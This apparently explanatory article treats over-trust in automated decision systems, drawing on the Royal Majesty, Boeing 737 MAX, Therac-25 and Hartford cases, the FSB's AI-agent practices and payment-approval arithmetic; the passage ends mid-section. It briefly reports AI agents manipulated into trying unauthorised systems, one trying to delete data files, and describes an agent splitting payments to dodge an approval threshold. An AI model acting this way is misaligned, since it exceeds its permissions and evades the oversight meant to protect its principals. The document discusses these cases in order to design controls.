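# Over-trust in automated decision systems in engineering and finance, and the review controls against it

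## What over-trust in an automated decision means

An automated decision system is software that calculates, recommends or carries out a decision. Examples include a program that works out the forces in a concrete structure, a bank's credit-scoring model, the router that sends a trading firm's orders to an exchange, and an aircraft's autopilot. The most recent examples are AI agents, which plan and carry out a series of actions through connected tools. Over-trust means relying on such a system for a particular use more than the evidence of its reliability for that use justifies. It has contributed to the failure of structures, aircraft, trading firms and markets. Engineers, airlines and financial regulators have built up controls against it, including limits on what a system may do alone, independent checks, human review, emergency stops and audits.

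Trusting an automated system without good reason is a separate fault from the system's own failure. Both occurred in the 1995 grounding of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*, and *Safety Recommendation* (1997), a letter from the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) to the cruise industry, distinguishes between them.

The ship left Bermuda for Boston on 9 June with 1,509 people on board. About 52 minutes after departure, the antenna cable of its satellite navigation (GPS) receiver came loose. The receiver switched to dead reckoning, an estimate of position from speed and heading, and signalled the change with a one-second beep and very small letters on a screen in the chart room behind the bridge. The autopilot's makers had not programmed it to detect the switch, so it steered by the estimate and stopped correcting for wind and current. By the next evening the ship was 17 miles off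 course, and it ran onto a shoal east of Nantucket. Nobody was hurt. Damage and lost revenue came to about $7 million.

The officers on watch also contributed to the grounding. The chief officer saw a buoy on the radar where he expected one but did not identify it by eye. He later explained that the display on the bridge console made that unnecessary. It was probably a different buoy. The second officer never saw the next buoy but told the master that he had. When lookouts then reported tower lights, a flashing red light, and blue and white water ahead, the second officer acknowledged the reports and did nothing. The ship also carried Loran-C, a radio navigation system that does not depend on satellites, and he knew it was accurate in those waters. The NTSB concluded that ordinary watchkeeping would have prevented the grounding, and that an autopilot able to compare the two position sources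 and sound an alarm when they disagreed might also have prevented it.

How far the officers lacked grounds for trusting the GPS is debatable. *On Your Watch*, a later study of the same voyage, treats it as a case of automation surprises and notes that the navigator had checked the equipment before departure and found it in perfect order. The officers therefore had some reason to trust the GPS at noon on 9 June. By the following evening, they were still relying on that check, now more than thirty hours old, despite a missing buoy and a row of lights that should not have been there.

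### Over-trust, bias and complacency

Lee and See (2004), in *Trust in Automation*, define overtrust as trust that exceeds a system's capabilities and distrust as trust that falls short of them. They distinguish trust, an attitude, from reliance, a behaviour. An operator may trust an autopilot, for example, but have no time to engage it. Someone approving a system will find it hard to judge trust against true capability, which nobody knows in advance, but can judge it against the evidence. By that standard, a bank that uses an untested credit model has over-trusted it, even if the model turns out to be excellent. Poor results don't show over-trust if the bank tested the model properly for that use and was unlucky.

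Lee and See also use the term "resolution" for how much trust changes when a system's capability changes. The officers on the *Royal Majesty* trusted the position data as much after its quality collapsed as they had before. The NTSB found that they did not know about the receiver's dead-reckoning mode.

Automation bias is the tendency to rely on a system's output, or the lack of an alert, instead of checking other available evidence. In an omission error, someone fails to act because the system flagged nothing. For example, a pilot may let the aircraft drift from its planned altitude because no alert sounds, even though the altimeter shows the drift. In a commission error, someone follows a wrong output, as pilots in a simulator did when they followed a faulty automated checklist and shut down the healthy engine. The *Royal Majesty*'s officers made both kinds of error. They did not question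 the position because no alarm sounded, and the chief officer mistook the wrong buoy for the right one because the console showed the wrong position.

Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx (2026), in *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?*, divide the bias differently, into a weak and a strong form. People with the weak form do not look at contrary evidence within easy reach, while those with the strong form know of the evidence and follow the system anyway. The chief officer, who did not identify the buoy, fits the weak form. The second officer, who heard the lookouts and sailed on, looks more like the strong one. On their account, an operator who had no contrary evidence available is not biased, and they would also excuse one with an unreasonable workload. This matters for blame because a reviewer with a few seconds per case may be rubber-stamping because the firm left no time for anything else.

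Researchers disagree about whether people over-trust automated decisions because they use the output as a shortcut to save effort or because they think too highly of the machine. Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, give the second explanation for both bias and complacency. Jovchevski and colleagues cite an experiment by Skitka and others that found only a weak link between believing in computers' superior judgement and making commission errors. This favours the effort explanation, though earlier work by the same group had found a strong link where the contrary information was easy to see. A firm should put the contrary evidence on the same screen as the recommendation if the problem is effort, but showing reviewers the system's past mistakes should do more if the problem is excessive trust.

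Automation complacency is reduced monitoring of a system that has usually worked. Parasuraman and Manzey found that it appears when people have several tasks at once and the manual ones compete for their attention, so a complacent operator is often busy with other work rather than idle.

### Four ways a trusted system goes wrong

A loan model illustrates the main possibilities. *De-Risking Automated Decisions* (Caetano, Davis and colleagues, 2022) describes a bank that feeds the transaction records of past borrowers to a machine-learning algorithm. The algorithm finds the patterns that go with repayment and produces a model that estimates each new applicant's probability of repaying. The bank's system then turns that probability into an approval or a refusal. The faults below are hypothetical.

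The model may rest on a wrong assumption. The bank has repayment records only for people to whom it once lent. If it assumes that the people it refused would have behaved the same way, the answer can be wrong even when every later calculation is correct. A badly stated objective can cause the same problem. Caetano and colleagues note that when management is unclear about what it wants, a machine will not use common sense to work it out.

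A bank may also use a sound model outside its intended conditions without changing the software, for example by applying a model built on salaried customers to the self-employed. Lee and See similarly describe misuse as relying on automation after inadvertently violating one of its critical assumptions.

Faulty implementation is the most familiar trouble. The model is right on paper and the program reads monthly income as annual income.

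The hardest harm to find by testing arises when many systems, each behaving soundly, act together. Suppose ten banks each have a good model that would pass its own test, and each model cuts lending when house prices fall. When all ten cut lending, borrowers who would otherwise have refinanced cannot, so defaults rise, prices fall further and every model cuts lending again.

A control that finds one of these faults may be useless against another. Running the same inputs through a second program can expose a coding error, but if both programs share a wrong assumption, they will agree and the agreement will look like confirmation. A stricter definition of an independent check therefore requires a second assessment that does not share the assumptions, data or software of the first. Real accidents also combine these faults. The *Royal Majesty*'s autopilot depended on the assumption that incoming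 positions were valid, the ship ran on dead reckoning far longer than anyone intended, and an installer had left the GPS receiver's external alarm unconnected.

### Bainbridge's ironies

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) is the classic account of what automation does to the people left in charge of it. It deals mainly with process plants, with some examples from the flight deck. It starts with a designer who thinks the operator is unreliable and tries to remove him. The designer automates whatever he knows how to automate and leaves the operator an arbitrary collection of tasks. Mostly, the operator must watch the automatic system and take over when it fails.

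Taking over from an automated system requires skill, which fades without use. An experienced operator moves a process to a new level smoothly and with few actions, while a novice makes it swing back and forth around the target. Bainbridge argues that after a long spell of monitoring, the experienced operator may have become a novice again, and he has to take over when something has already gone wrong and the job requires more skill than usual. His knowledge of the process fades too, because recall depends on how often people use what they know. He also has little time to learn the current state of the process. Operators of manual plants would arrive fifteen to thirty minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing, but an operator responding to an alarm can't do that. Bainbridge also reported a concern that the automated plants of the time depended on skills their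 operators had learned under manual control, which the next generation would not have.

In the vigilance studies that Bainbridge cites, even highly motivated people could not keep effective visual attention for more than about half an hour on a display where very little happens. An alarm therefore has to monitor the display, and somebody has to notice when the alarm is not working. A worse difficulty is that the firm installed the computer because it decides faster or better than a person, so the person cannot check its decisions as they happen and can only judge whether the results look acceptable. If human judgement was not good enough to make the decision, it is hard to see why it would be good enough to overrule the computer. Bainbridge calls this monitoring "an impossible task". She also concludes that the most successful systems, which almost never need a person, may need the largest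 investment in training, because they give their operators the least practice.

Bainbridge's paper relies on other people's studies and reports no new experiment. Much of its argument depends on time pressure, and Bainbridge grants that people can be impressive problem solvers without it. The argument applies fully to a trader supervising a program that sends orders in fractions of a second. It applies only partly to an engineer with a week to review a structural calculation. He has enough time, but if software has done every such calculation since he graduated, he may lack the practice needed to notice a wrong number. Better computers have not removed the problem. *The ironies of automation... still going strong at 30?* (Baxter, Rooksby and colleagues, 2012) uses case studies from three domains to identify where the ironies persist.

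### Use, misuse, disuse and abuse

Over-trust is only one of the problems in how people and automation work together. In 1997 Parasuraman and Riley divided the subject into use, misuse, disuse and abuse. Use is voluntarily turning automation on or off. Misuse is over-reliance on automation, usually caused by over-trust, and it leads to monitoring failures and biased decisions. Disuse is neglecting automation that would have helped. Abuse occurs when designers and managers automate a function without due regard for the effect on human performance. The operator is then left with whatever tasks remain, as Bainbridge also described.

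Disuse commonly comes from false alarms, and Parasuraman and Riley trace many of these to designers who set the alarm's sensitivity without considering how rare the danger is. Suppose one hour in 10,000 is dangerous, and an alarm catches 95% of dangerous hours and sounds wrongly in only 1% of safe ones. In a million hours, 100 of them dangerous, it will give 95 true alarms and 9,999 false ones. Fewer than one alarm in a hundred is real, so an operator who learns from experience to ignore it is being reasonable.

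Other disuse is harder to justify. Jovchevski and colleagues point to research on algorithm aversion, in which people who have seen an algorithm err discount or override its advice even where it demonstrably outperforms human judgement. Bainbridge knew of a plant where managers had to be present on the night shift or the operators would switch the process to manual. So a remedy for over-trust can leave people trusting the system too little, and a firm that responds to every incident with another warning may train its staff to ignore all warnings.

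Abuse of automation encourages misuse. The manufacturer of the *Royal Majesty*'s autopilot offered classroom and simulator training, but the ship's owner bought none. The second officer learned the system by reading the manuals, watching colleagues and operating it under their supervision, almost always while it was working properly. The NTSB listed the officers' over-reliance as only one part of the probable cause, along with the company's training and the design of the bridge system.

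### The expected loss from uncaught errors

One line of bookkeeping connects all this to the controls:

expected loss = number of decisions × error rate × (1 − catch rate) × loss per uncaught error

The catch rate is the share of the system's wrong decisions that a reviewer or monitor detects. Suppose a hypothetical lender's system decides 100,000 loan applications a year and gets 2% of them wrong. Reviewers catch 60% of the errors, and each one they miss costs the lender $5,000 on average. The system makes 2,000 wrong decisions a year, reviewers miss 800 of them, and the lender should expect to lose $4 million. Each kind of control mainly changes one factor in this calculation.

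| Term | Illustration | Controls that act on it |
|---|---|---|
| Number of decisions | 100,000 | Rules on what the system may decide without approval; kill switches, which stop its actions at once |
| Error rate | 2% | Independent checks; model validation, which tests a model's concept, construction and accuracy for its use; review of software changes |
| Catch rate | 60% | Human review, monitoring, audit |
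| Loss per uncaught error | $5,000 | Order and position limits; circuit breakers, which halt trading after a large price move; emergency takeover |

A firm over-trusts its automated decision system when it acts as if the error rate is lower, or the catch rate higher, than its evidence supports.

Changing one term of the formula while holding the rest fixed is unsafe, because complacency can lower the catch rate when the error rate falls. Suppose the lender improves its model and halves the error rate to 1%. Reviewers now see fewer mistakes and grow used to approving, so their catch rate falls from 60% to 20%. The system makes 1,000 errors, 800 get through, and the loss is still $4 million.

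An average error rate also doesn't show whether errors occur together. Instead of a scattered 2% of errors, the lender might have a software fault with a one-in-fifty chance each year of making all 100,000 decisions wrong. The average error rate would still be 2%, and at the same catch rate the expected loss would still be $4 million a year. But the lender would lose nothing in forty-nine years out of fifty and $200 million in the other. A lender with $50 million of capital would survive the scattered errors but not the fault. The loss may even exceed $200 million, because a lender selling 40,000 bad loans at once will get less for each than one selling 800.

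Reviewers may also err on the same cases as the system. The catch rate covers only the 2,000 applications that the system got wrong, and those are likely to be unusual, so reviewers' accuracy on all applications may overstate it. If reviewers judge 90% of all applications correctly and the firm uses 90% as the catch rate, it will expect 200 uncaught errors and a loss of $1 million. But if the reviewers work from the same data as the system and reach the same wrong answer on 1,200 of the 2,000, the true catch rate is 40% and the loss is $6 million.

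A second reviewer helps only to the extent that the two reviewers miss different errors. If each independently misses 40% of errors, both will miss 16% (0.4 × 0.4), or 320 out of 2,000. If they have the same training and blind spots, they will miss the same 40%, and the second reviewer will catch no additional errors.

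## Deciding what the system may do without approval

The number of decisions a system makes alone is the term in the expected-loss formula that a firm controls most directly. The firm can set that number before the system starts work, and should set it separately for each type of action. An accounts agent may read invoices reliably and still be a poor choice for changing a supplier's bank details, even though the same software does both.

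### Rating each action

The first step is to list everything the system can do, which is often more than the firm wants it to do. DIGIT's *12 Steps to Safer AI Adoption in Financial Services* (2026), an article on guidance from the Financial Stability Board (FSB), which coordinates financial authorities internationally, describes a large life insurer's tests of its AI agents. Testers could manipulate the agents into trying to access systems the agents weren't authorized to use, and one agent tried to delete data files. A list based on the agents' intended tasks would have missed both actions.

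Each action then needs four ratings. The worst consequence is the largest loss the action could cause, including the loss from repeating the same mistake until someone stops it. Reversibility is whether the firm can undo the action, by when and at what cost. Speed is whether the harm would arrive before anyone could notice and intervene, in which case supervision won't prevent it. Visibility is whether someone would come across the error during ordinary work. Suppose a billing system overcharges 100,000 customers by $2 a month. Each error is small and refundable, but if nobody notices for three years, the firm owes $7.2 million.

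The firm then chooses one of four permissions:

- **Advice only.** The system recommends and a person acts by separate means, so the system needs no access to the payment network or the flight controls.
- **Action after approval.** The system has that access and waits for consent. A fault in the approval step can therefore let an action through.
- **Action within limits.** The system acts alone up to a certain amount, rate or range, and beyond that it stops or asks.
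- **Free action.** The system acts without asking anyone.

The strictest permission required by any one rating should apply, rather than an average, because a good rating on speed doesn't offset an irreversible loss. The table applies this rule to a hypothetical agent that pays a company's suppliers.

| Action | Worst consequence | Reversible? | Speed of harm | Would anyone see the error? | Permission |
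|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Match an invoice to an order | A wrong match | Yes, until payment | Days | Yes, at payment | Free action |
| Pay a known supplier | Loss of the payment, many times over if it repeats | Sometimes | Seconds | Only when someone reconciles the accounts | Action within limits |
| Change a supplier's bank details | Every later payment goes to a thief | Not once the money has moved | Days | Only when the real supplier complains | Action after approval |
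| End a supplier's contract | Loss of a supplier the company depends on | Rarely | Weeks | Yes, but late | Advice only |

The table omits deleting payment records because the agent does not need to do it, and the company should remove that access altogether. Some errors are also hard for an approver to see. Someone approving new bank details cannot verify them from the invoice that supplied them, and should telephone the supplier on a number the company already had.

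### How aviation sets reliability by severity

Civil aviation has a formal version of this procedure. Under the US Federal Aviation Administration's (FAA) safety rule for the systems of large aircraft, 25.1309, and its accompanying guidance, a manufacturer lists the ways each function could fail and classifies each failure by its effect. This step is called hazard classification, and the class determines how rare the failure must be. The last column below uses an example fleet of 1,000 aircraft that each fly 3,000 hours a year.

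| Class | Effect | Highest acceptable probability per flight hour | Failures a year in the fleet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Major | Significantly smaller safety margins or more work for the crew, possibly injuries | 1 in 100,000 | 30 |
| Hazardous | Large loss of safety margin, a crew too overloaded to rely on, serious or fatal injury to a few people | 1 in 10 million | 0.3 |
| Catastrophic | Multiple deaths, usually with loss of the aircraft | 1 in 1 billion | 0.003 |

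A manufacturer that classifies a failure as major when it is really catastrophic may therefore accept it 10,000 times too often.

Severity also determines how much redundancy a function needs. No single failure may cause a catastrophe, however unlikely that failure is. If one sensor fails once in 100,000 hours, two independent sensors will both fail in the same hour about once in 10 billion hours, but that figure holds only if ice, a bad repair or a shared power supply can't disable both. When two sensors disagree, their readings alone don't show which is wrong. Two are still enough for a function the aircraft can do without, because the computer can switch that function off. A function the aircraft needs throughout the flight usually requires a third source to identify the faulty reading.

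Engineers can't measure a failure rate for software as they can for a sensor that wears out, so aviation bases the rigour of software development on how severe a failure would be. Under DO-178C, the industry's standard for airborne software, a program must meet 71 objectives for planning, testing and checking if its failure could be catastrophic, and 26 if its failure would be minor.

All of this rests on the classification, and the classification often rests on a guess about what the pilots will do.

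### The Boeing 737 MAX

Boeing wanted the 737 MAX to handle like the previous 737 so that pilots could switch to it without simulator training. It had promised Southwest Airlines a $1 million discount per aircraft if they needed that training, according to *The Design, Development and Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (US House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, 2020).

The MAX had larger engines, which Boeing mounted further forward and higher. At a high angle of attack, the angle between the wing and the oncoming air, the engine housings produced extra lift that pushed the nose up. This made the control column feel lighter as the aircraft approached a stall, but certification rules require the pull to get heavier. To correct this, Boeing added the Manoeuvring Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), software that pushed the nose down by turning the horizontal stabiliser,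 the small wing at the tail. It operated only when a pilot was flying by hand with the flaps retracted.

Boeing originally designed MCAS for tight turns at high speed. It activated only when both the angle of attack and the g-force were high, and it could turn the stabiliser by at most 0.6 degrees. In 2016, after test flights showed a similar handling problem at low speed, Boeing extended MCAS to cover it. Slow flight doesn't produce high g-forces, so Boeing dropped that condition. The stabiliser also has less effect at low speed, so Boeing raised the limit to 2.5 degrees, which MCAS could apply in a little over nine seconds. If the pilot corrected the movement with the electric trim switches on the control column and the angle of attack still read high, MCAS would activate again five seconds later.

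The aircraft had two angle-of-attack sensors, one on each side of the nose. MCAS used only one per flight and did not compare its readings with the other's. The House committee found that a Boeing engineer had asked in 2015 whether this made MCAS vulnerable to a single failed sensor, but Boeing did not change the design.

Boeing classified an unwanted MCAS activation in normal flight as major, and kept that rating after extending the system. A catastrophic rating would have made the single sensor unacceptable. Boeing assumed that pilots would notice the movement, pull back, correct it with the trim switches and, if it persisted, cut power to the stabiliser's motor. FAA guidance allowed about four seconds for such a response. According to the House committee, a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond in a simulator in 2012 and called the result catastrophic.

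The NTSB (2019) found, in *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process and the Effects of Multiple Alerts and Indications on Pilot Performance*, that Boeing had tested the assumption by simulating the stabiliser's movement without the false sensor reading that would cause it. On a real flight, that reading would also trigger a stall warning that shakes the control column, and alerts about airspeed and altitude. Boeing had therefore not measured how pilots handled several problems at once, as the pilots of the accident flights had to. Those pilots also had no description of MCAS, because the FAA had agreed to Boeing's request to leave it out of the pilots' manual. The House committee found that the officials responsible for training did not know Boeing had made MCAS more powerful.

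On 28 October 2018 Lion Air's engineers in Bali fitted a replacement left sensor that read about 21 degrees too high because a repair shop had miscalibrated it. MCAS activated on that evening's flight, and the crew, who had a third pilot in the cockpit, cut power to the stabiliser motor and flew on to Jakarta. They didn't record in the log that the control column had shaken or which procedure they had used. The next morning the aircraft took off as flight 610. MCAS pushed the nose down more than twenty times. The captain repeatedly countered it, then handed control to the first officer, whose corrections were too short to offset it. The aircraft hit the Java Sea about eleven minutes after take-off, killing all 189 people on board.

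The final report on the flight by Indonesia's National Transportation Safety Committee (2019) listed nine contributing factors. They include Boeing's wrong assumption about pilots, the single sensor it accepted because of that assumption, the missing guidance on MCAS, and the airline's incomplete log. The committee noted that Boeing's assumption had been consistent with industry guidelines, so the guidelines were partly at fault.

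The FAA then ordered airlines to remind pilots of the procedure for a runaway stabiliser. In a risk analysis that December, the agency estimated that without a correction the MAX could suffer about fifteen more fatal crashes over the life of the fleet. It let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on new software.

On 10 March 2019 the left sensor of Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 failed shortly after take-off from Addis Ababa, and its reading jumped to about 75 degrees. MCAS pushed the nose down. The crew cut power to the stabiliser motor, as the reminder had advised, but at their speed the force of the air made the manual trim wheel too hard to turn. They restored the power, MCAS activated again, and the aircraft crashed six minutes after take-off, killing all 157 people on board.

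In its final report, Ethiopia's Aircraft Accident Investigation Bureau (2022) attributed the crash to MCAS and the sensor's failure to an electrical fault. The NTSB agreed about MCAS but objected that the bureau had paid too little attention to the crew's performance, and thought that a bird had probably struck the sensor. The disagreement matters more for pilot training and the sensor's maker than for the design of MCAS, because birds will sometimes hit a vane on the outside of an aircraft.

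Regulators grounded the MAX, and the FAA cleared it to fly again in November 2020. The new MCAS compares the readings from both angle-of-attack sensors and shuts off if they differ by more than 5.5 degrees. It activates only once for each rise in the angle of attack, and pilots can always overcome it with the control column.

### The Therac-25

The Therac-25 was a radiotherapy machine made by Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL). It gave six patients massive overdoses between June 1985 and January 1987, and at least three died of their injuries. Leveson and Turner (1993) reconstructed the events in *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents*.

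The Therac-25 treated patients with either electrons or X-rays. For electron treatment, it used a weak beam that magnets spread over the treatment area. For X-rays, it fired a beam about a hundred times stronger at a metal target. A turntable moved the right equipment into place, and the strong beam could kill a patient if the target wasn't in front of it. On the earlier Therac-20, protective circuits and mechanical interlocks prevented this independently of the computer. AECL, the manufacturer, left them out of the Therac-25 and relied on software, some of it carried over from the older machines.

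In its 1983 safety analysis, AECL excluded programming errors on the grounds that extensive testing had reduced them. It put the chance of the computer selecting the wrong energy at 1 in 100 billion. Leveson and Turner found no justification for that number.

In March 1986 an operator in Tyler, Texas, prepared an electron treatment. The overdose happened as follows:

1. She typed "x" for X-rays out of habit, and the software began setting the machine's magnets, which took about eight seconds.
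2. She saw the mistake, moved the cursor back, typed "e" for electrons and returned to the bottom of the screen before the eight seconds were up.
3. The software ran several tasks at the same time. The one that set the beam missed her correction, while the one that controlled the turntable used it.
4. The machine fired a beam of X-ray strength with the turntable in the electron position and no target in the way.
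5. It then stopped and displayed "Malfunction 54", which the operating manual did not explain, along with a reading that suggested too small a dose. The operator was used to minor stoppages, so she pressed the key to proceed and the machine fired again.

The prescription was for 180 rads, but later estimates put the actual dose at 16,500 to 25,000. The patient died five months after the treatment. In April the same thing happened at the same hospital to another patient, who died within weeks. The hospital's physicist and the operator then worked out how to reproduce the malfunction, which AECL's engineers had not managed to do. It depended on how fast the operator edited the screen.

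AECL had been denying for almost a year that its machine could overdose patients. After the first overdose, in Georgia, the hospital's physicist asked whether the machine could deliver electrons without spreading the beam, and AECL said it could not. After the second, in Ontario, AECL suspected a small switch on the turntable, although it could not reproduce the fault. It modified the machine and claimed the machine was now at least 100,000 times safer. When a hospital in Yakima, Washington, reported a burn, AECL answered that no malfunction or operator error could have caused it. It also told the Tyler hospital that it knew of no other overdoses.

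The best evidence that the Therac-25's missing hardware interlocks mattered comes from the Therac-20, whose software contained the same fault. At the University of Chicago, students who entered commands in unusual sequences kept blowing the Therac-20's fuses. Its protective circuits were shutting off the beam, so nobody received an overdose.

Repairing the fault would not have prevented the last overdose, at Yakima in January 1987, which came from an unrelated error. A counter in the program returned to zero on every 256th pass, and on that pass the software skipped its check of the turntable. AECL eventually added hardware protection, including an independent circuit that could shut off the beam after a single pulse. That would help against undiscovered software faults.

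### The safeguard that was missing

Both manufacturers removed an independent safeguard because they trusted the automation that remained. AECL dropped the interlocks, and Boeing dropped the g-force condition without adding the second angle-of-attack sensor in its place. Boeing also had other reasons, as the House committee documents pressure to keep down cost and training. But Boeing still had to show in its safety case that one sensor was enough, and it did so by counting the pilot as the backup. AECL's operator was a poor backup too, because the display pointed to the wrong conclusion.

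The four ratings would have exposed the problem with the later version of MCAS. Its worst consequence was the loss of the aircraft, and pilots near the ground had little height in which to reverse its action. It moved the stabiliser within seconds, and the crew did not know it existed. The ratings might have justified letting the original version act within limits. Boeing then made it four times as powerful and removed one of its two triggers, and either change should have prompted a new rating. The MCAS software did what Boeing had specified, so better coding would not have prevented the crashes.

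### The Financial Stability Board's practices for AI agents

For AI agents, finance has nothing as strict as aviation's hazard classes, but it now has some guidance on their permissions. The FSB's *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) appeared as a draft on 10 June and in final form on 15 October. Its twelve practices are voluntary, and the FSB does not intend them as an international standard. Firms can adapt them to their size and the risk of each use.

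The reasons given for controlling agents closely match the ratings above. The Standard's *Global watchdog calls for tighter controls on agentic AI in finance* reported the FSB draft's warning that agents' risks can "materialise at great speed", and that staff may be unaware of an agent's deviation or unable to intervene quickly. On reversibility, Stephen T, who responded to the consultation as an individual, quoted the draft's admission that overriding or repairing an agent's actions "can be difficult or impossible". He asked the FSB to add tested deactivation, which would require firms to show that they can switch an agent off.

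The draft lists several forms of human oversight. With a "human in the loop", a person approves every decision, which the FSB thinks suitable where accuracy matters more than speed, as with a health insurance claim. With a "human on the loop", a person steps in periodically or in response to a trigger such as a low confidence score. A "human in command" sets the guardrails and decides how much autonomy the system has. Roughly, the first form lets the system act only after approval, the second lets it act within limits, and the third is the earlier decision about which of the two to allow.

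The draft is more specific about agents. Firms define which actions are prohibited and which need approval, including high-risk actions and any step outside the scope people originally set. They give each agent the minimum access its task requires, and restrict its contact with outside systems until they are confident it is safe. Where agents handle money, the controls include approval by one or two people above a certain value, a person between the agent and the payment system, and a record of every transaction. Firms also check for people who approve everything an agent recommends, since approvers may not notice errors.

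The FSB strengthened its advice on agents in the final text. CNA's *Global financial watchdog calls for more human oversight of agentic AI* reports that firms should now set clear, risk-based triggers for when an agent must seek human approval, and that more intensive oversight will be critical in higher-risk uses. The FSB attributed the change to feedback on the draft, firms' growing interest in agents, and the distinct risks of agents.

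The rule for when a payment needs approval can take account of risks other than its size. Paying $400 to an account that nobody has used before may deserve more attention than paying $40,000 to a landlord of ten years. A trigger based on the agent's own confidence score will not fire when the agent is confidently wrong, a weakness it shares with MCAS's reliance on a single sensor. Triggers based on the amount, the recipient or the system the agent is trying to reach don't depend on the agent's judgement.

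The FSB also withdrew its draft advice that firms adapt their human resources controls to treat agents as "synthetic employees". The final version, as quoted by CNA, instead warns that agents "do not reason like humans" and may interpret goals in unexpected ways. The employee analogy is still partly useful, since an agent should have its own identity, a limit on its authority and someone responsible for it. But a clerk's spending limit also relies on unwritten constraints, such as the clerk's typing speed and fear of dismissal, that don't apply to an agent. An agent's role can also change more abruptly than a clerk's. PYMNTS's *FSB Says Banks Need to Have Company-Wide AI Regulation* (2026) quotes a further warning from the final text that agents' actions and capabilities can change over time, especially with new tools or prompts. A firm should therefore repeat its ratings whenever it connects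 an agent to something new, as Boeing should have done when it extended MCAS.

The draft does not say what the "certain value" for approval should be. Each firm has to work that out from its own payments.

### Choosing a threshold for a payment agent

Suppose the supplier-payment agent from the earlier table handles 10,000 invoices a month, worth $20.6 million. Of these, 7,000 are below $1,000 and total $2.1 million; 2,200 are between $1,000 and $5,000 and total $5.5 million; 700 are between $5,000 and $25,000 and total $7 million; and 100 are above $25,000 and total $6 million. Each review takes ten minutes. All the figures are illustrative.

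| Approval needed above | Reviews a month | Reviewers' hours | Value paid without approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | 3,000 | 500 | $2.1 million (10%) |
| $5,000 | 800 | 133 | $7.6 million (37%) |
| $25,000 | 100 | 17 | $14.6 million (71%) |

A review is worth its cost when the loss it can be expected to prevent is larger:

payment × error rate × catch rate > cost of the review

Suppose one payment in 250 (0.4%) is wrong, the company loses the whole amount of a wrong payment, and reviewers catch half the errors. A ten-minute review at $60 an hour costs $10. Review then breaks even on a payment of $10 ÷ (0.004 × 0.5), or $5,000.

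The table gives the same answer. Lowering the threshold from $25,000 to $5,000 adds 700 reviews, which cost $7,000 and save $14,000. Lowering it further to $1,000 adds another 2,200, which cost $22,000 but save only $11,000. The result depends heavily on the catch rate. If hurried reviewers catch only 10% of errors, the break-even payment rises to $25,000, and most of the 800 reviews cost more than they save.

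If a company requires approval only for payments of $5,000 or more, an agent can still pay a $100,000 invoice without approval by splitting it into 21 payments of about $4,762. It may do so because a thief has manipulated it, or because it has instructions to pay on time and smaller payments avoid the delay. An agent making one payment a second, each just under the threshold, could send out almost $18 million in an hour without approval.

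The company therefore needs cumulative limits as well. A person should approve any payment that would take the agent's unapproved payments to one supplier above $5,000 in any thirty days. The second of the 21 payments would breach this limit. A thief could get round it by inventing a hundred suppliers, so another limit should cover all unapproved payments together. These normally total about $360,000 per working day, so a limit of $500,000 leaves room for busy days. It should apply to any 24 hours rather than to each calendar day, because otherwise the agent could pay out $500,000 just before midnight and the same again just after.

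These limits add to the reviewers' work. Some honest suppliers send several small invoices a month, and the first payment to any new bank account should need approval whatever its size. If the two rules add 400 reviews a month, the total rises from 800 to 1,200, which takes 200 hours of work. The company needs enough staff for that before it switches the agent on.

The payment system should enforce the limits, because a malfunctioning agent can't be relied on to follow instructions in its own prompt. When the total reaches $500,000, the system should block unapproved payments until a person has investigated the cause. If they resumed automatically after 24 hours, a fault that began on Friday evening could cost $1.5 million by Monday morning. Unlike the approval threshold, which was based on the average cost of errors, the cumulative limit must be based on how much the company can afford to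 lose at once. If that is less than $500,000, the company must set a lower limit and accept that unapproved payments will stop on some busy days.

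## Checking an engineering calculation done by computer

An engineer decides what to build using the figures from a structural analysis program, and the danger is that the engineer accepts a wrong figure. The main control is therefore a check of the calculation. This check has to cover much more than the arithmetic, because established programs rarely get the arithmetic wrong.

### What the program computes

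The engineer first replaces the real structure with a simplified version, or idealisation. A steel frame becomes straight lines meeting at joints, and a concrete wall becomes small blocks, or finite elements. The engineer specifies each piece's stiffness, the structure's supports and the loads it carries. The program then solves a large set of simultaneous equations, Ku = f, where f lists the loads, K describes the stiffness and u is the unknown movement of every joint or block corner. It calculates the forces and stresses from these movements.

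For curved or solid shapes, the result is an approximation because the program assumes a simple pattern of movement inside each element. *The Sleipner Incident* (2016), a study from NAFEMS, an international association for engineering simulation, notes that the usual elements fit together without gaps but that their stresses only roughly balance the loads. The balance improves as the elements get smaller.

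A program may print a force to six figures, but those figures show only how precisely it solved the equations. It will print just as many if the model includes a support that the real structure won't have. A basic analysis also calculates the compression in a bar without checking whether the bar will buckle. The engineer checks for buckling separately and supplies the length used in that check.

### The Hartford Civic Center roof

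The roof of the Hartford Civic Center in Connecticut was a 300-by-360-foot space frame, a three-dimensional lattice of steel bars. *Another Look at Hartford Civic Center Coliseum Collapse* (Martin and Delatte, 2001) describes two horizontal grids 21 feet apart with diagonals between them. The bars of the upper grid were 30 feet long, and the designers relied on extra diagonals to brace each bar at its midpoint, so that the unbraced lengths would be 15 feet. According to Engineers Ireland's *Hartford stadium collapse*, the designers had persuaded the city to buy analysis software for the job by promising to save half a million dollars in construction.

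Along the roof's outer edges, the braces lay in the same sloping plane as the bars they were meant to hold. They stopped each bar from moving within that plane, but it could still bow out of the plane along its full 30 feet. The inner bars had only partial bracing. The computer model couldn't show any of this because it left out the intermediate braces and applied the roof's weight only at the main joints. Lev Zetlin Associates (LZA), the firm that investigated for the city, concluded that a fuller model would have revealed the instability.

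A short hand calculation shows how much the bracing mattered. Euler's formula gives the load at which a slender bar with hinged ends buckles:

P = π²EI/L²

Here E is the stiffness of the material, I measures the cross-section's resistance to bending, and L is the unbraced length. Doubling L cuts P to a quarter. The Hartford bars had a cross-shaped section made of four steel angles. For example, with 5-inch angles 5/16 of an inch thick and ¾-inch gaps between them, I is about 67 inches⁴. E is 29 million pounds per square inch, so the bar buckles at about 590,000 pounds if its unbraced length is 15 feet and at about 150,000 pounds if it is 30 feet. The 590,000-pound figure is too high in practice because ordinary steel would yield at about 440,000 pounds. Standard US design formulas allow for this and still put the loss of strength from doubling the unbraced length at about 60%.

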